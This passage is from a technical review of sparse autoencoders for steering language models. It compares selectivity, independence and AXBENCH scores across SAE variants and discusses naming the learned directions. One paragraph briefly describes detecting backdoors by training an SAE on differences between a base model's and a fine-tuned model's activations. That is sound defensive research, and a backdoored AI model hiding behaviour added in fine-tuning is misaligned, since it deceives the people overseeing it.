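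*Who Guards the Guardians?* warns that scores based on classifiers need about 500 samples to be reliable, and the test set of 1,007 sentences is large enough. Some spreading across latents is unavoidable, since a domain with four values needs three directions. But ten latents are more than any of these concepts needs, so the SSAEs did not reach the one-latent-per-concept code that the theorem guarantees. One would expect only high informativeness and explicitness from the weaker, linear grade of identifiability.

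### Steering one latent at a time

If most latents track only one concept, we might expect steering with one to affect only that concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues selected the latent that correlated most strongly with each concept value. They set it to five times its maximum value in the training data, decoded the edited code and added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error. A probe on the model's final layer then measured how the log-odds of each concept value changed.

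Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ after steering with the latent for value $i$. Selectivity compares the intended change with the latent's effects on other concepts, and independence compares it with the effects that other concepts' latents have on the same value:

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j|\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j|\Delta_{ji}|}.$$

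Both sums leave out the values of concept $i$, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. Each sum has seven to nine terms, so a latent that changed everything equally would have a selectivity of only about 0.13, and a highly selective one could score well above 1.

The table gives the mean scores that Mueller and colleagues report for ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs and SSAEs, with the best score for any concept value in brackets.

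| Method | Training correlation | Independence, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma-2-2B | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU SAE | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK SAE | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK SAE | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
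| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering usually increased the intended concept, but it changed others too. An SSAE selectivity of 0.29 means that an average unrelated value changed roughly 43% as much as the target, and 0.50 means about 25%. The figure for TopK SAEs was between 15% and 28%. TopK SAEs had a higher mean selectivity than SSAEs in all four comparisons, even though only SSAEs have an identifiability theorem. The best SSAE latent had a selectivity of 1.29, so steering could change some concepts with little effect on others.

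One possible explanation is that the latents that detect a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with latents selected by gradient attribution, which estimates how much each latent affects the probe's output. These latents had much larger effects but were generally slightly less selective.

Some of the side effects of standard SAEs could come from the language model itself. Standard SAEs edit a middle layer, and later layers might, for example, make the passive voice more likely once the text seems scientific. SSAEs edit the final layer, where the probe also reads the activation, so later layers can't cause their side effects. Since the probes could tell the concepts apart, the SSAE columns probably mixed them.

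This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the test didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The concepts had a few fixed values instead of varying continuously, and training limited the L1 norm instead of the number of active latents. The result also depends on the selection method, which picks a latent that detects the concept. As the sentiment and formality example showed, a latent can track its concept perfectly while its column also changes another concept.

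### How can effects add up and still be mixed?

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two latents at once and compared the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. They call the latents disjoint if the sum predicts the combined effect. Across steering strengths from 0.1 to 5, the $R^2$ between predicted and actual changes was at least 0.98 for every method. The latents therefore barely interacted, although each affected several concepts.

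These two findings are compatible. Suppose that latent A raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and of the past tense by 1, while latent B raises them by 0.5 and 3. Steering with both raises them by 2.5 and 4, so the effects add exactly even though each latent changes both concepts.

In general, take a linear probe for concept $j$ with weights $\mathbf{w}_j$. Adding $m$ times column $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $n$ times column $\mathbf{d}_k$ to the activation it reads changes its output by

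$$m\,\mathbf{w}_j^\top\mathbf{d}_i + n\,\mathbf{w}_j^\top\mathbf{d}_k.$$

The sum has no term in which the two latents interact. Steering with latent $i$ is selective only if $\mathbf{w}_j^\top\mathbf{d}_i$ is close to zero for every other concept $j$, and the sum does not require this.

The same formula makes the SSAE result for disjointness less informative than it looks. An SSAE edits the same activation that the probe takes as input, so the effects must add up whatever the columns are. Edits with the middle-layer SAEs pass through the rest of the network first, so it is informative that their effects still nearly add up. But $R^2$ can be high despite small interactions when the steering strength varies this much.

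### Do SAEs steer as well as simpler methods?

The tests so far mostly compare autoencoders with one another, but *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other steering methods, such as prompting, fine-tuning and mean differences. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the target concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. SAEs did worse than even simple baselines.

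Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the benchmark had used the wrong latents. In one of their examples, steering strongly with a latent that is active on the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a latent that promotes words about hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Arad and colleagues find latents of the second kind by amplifying each latent on a neutral prompt and checking whether the words its column favours become likely. This gives an output score that needs no labels. The table compares their results with those of Wu and colleagues on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. ReFT-r1 is a supervised method that also edits activations.

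| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Low-rank adaptation | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues tested it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues tested it, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered SAE scores are roughly three times those reported by Wu and colleagues. But Arad and colleagues got higher scores than Wu and colleagues even without the filter, so other differences in their set-up must explain part of the gain. The comparison with other methods also favors SAEs, because the filter removes concepts whose latents steer badly and no similar filter was applied to the other methods.

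Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, obtained a similar improvement with labels. They matched SAE latents to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several sites, the SAEs did almost as well as low-rank adaptation, but prompting was still better. Here too, the scores cover only the 50 best matches per site, so they don't show how well an SAE would handle a concept chosen in advance.

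Part of the problem may be that a concept is split across several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions resemble that of a probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well, and combining them may help. This fits the finding that concepts are spread over about ten latents, and SSAE users could also try combining latents.

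These studies didn't test SSAEs. Their scores also don't measure selectivity, so a latent for baseball could get a perfect score even if it also made every answer more cheerful.

### Can people name the directions?

Joshi and colleagues didn't systematically test how well people can name SSAE columns by steering with them. They also left out "by design" the dashboards researchers use to inspect latents, because they saw their contribution as theoretical. Mueller and colleagues used labels to find the right latents, so their test doesn't show whether a person could have named those latents without labels.

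The closest test so far is of a related method. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) start from the mean difference between two sets of texts, such as answers to medical questions and answers to general instructions, and try to split it into its parts. They pair each token's activation from the first set with the most similar one from the second, and train a small autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has 16 latents, about four of which are active at a time. Unlike SSAE latents, these can't be negative, because the method is designed to find only directions that lead from the second set to the first.

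A language model then named each column by comparing steered and unsteered answers to ten instructions. The names for the medical texts included "Medical treatment and procedure jargon" and "Cell-signaling and gene-regulation terminology". Other language models checked the names against new steered answers and removed columns that were irrelevant to the dataset or duplicated others. Between two and seven of the 16 columns remained, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

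To test whether these columns had consistent effects, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the answers to 128 further instructions and had a language model describe what each answer had gained. They measured how similar the descriptions were. For the medical texts, the average similarity was 0.33 to 0.46 for the remaining columns and 0.14 to 0.21 for the mean difference. On a second dataset of unsafe and safe answers, the columns were more consistent than the mean difference in three of four settings.

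Part of this advantage came from the filtering. Applying the same filter to randomly chosen differences between activations also made them more consistent, although the autoencoder still did better in most settings. The study supports steering as a way to name directions learned from differences, but it doesn't test whether another training run would find the same directions.

It also tests selectivity only partly. Different columns changed the answers in clearly different ways, but they could still share a side effect, such as making every answer more formal.

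Researchers have also encoded differences between models rather than between texts. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) subtracts a base model's activation from that of a fine-tuned version and trains an SAE on the differences, to look for hidden behaviour that fine-tuning added. This method is not an SSAE, because it uses a ReLU encoder and the change comes from the model's weights, not the text.

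How easy a feature is to name seems only loosely related to how useful it is for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 standard SAEs on three language models to compare the two in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*. Jørgensen and Hansen summarise the result as "some correlation", strongest for very sparse JumpReLU SAEs, but in their own experiments sparser SAEs did not steer much better.
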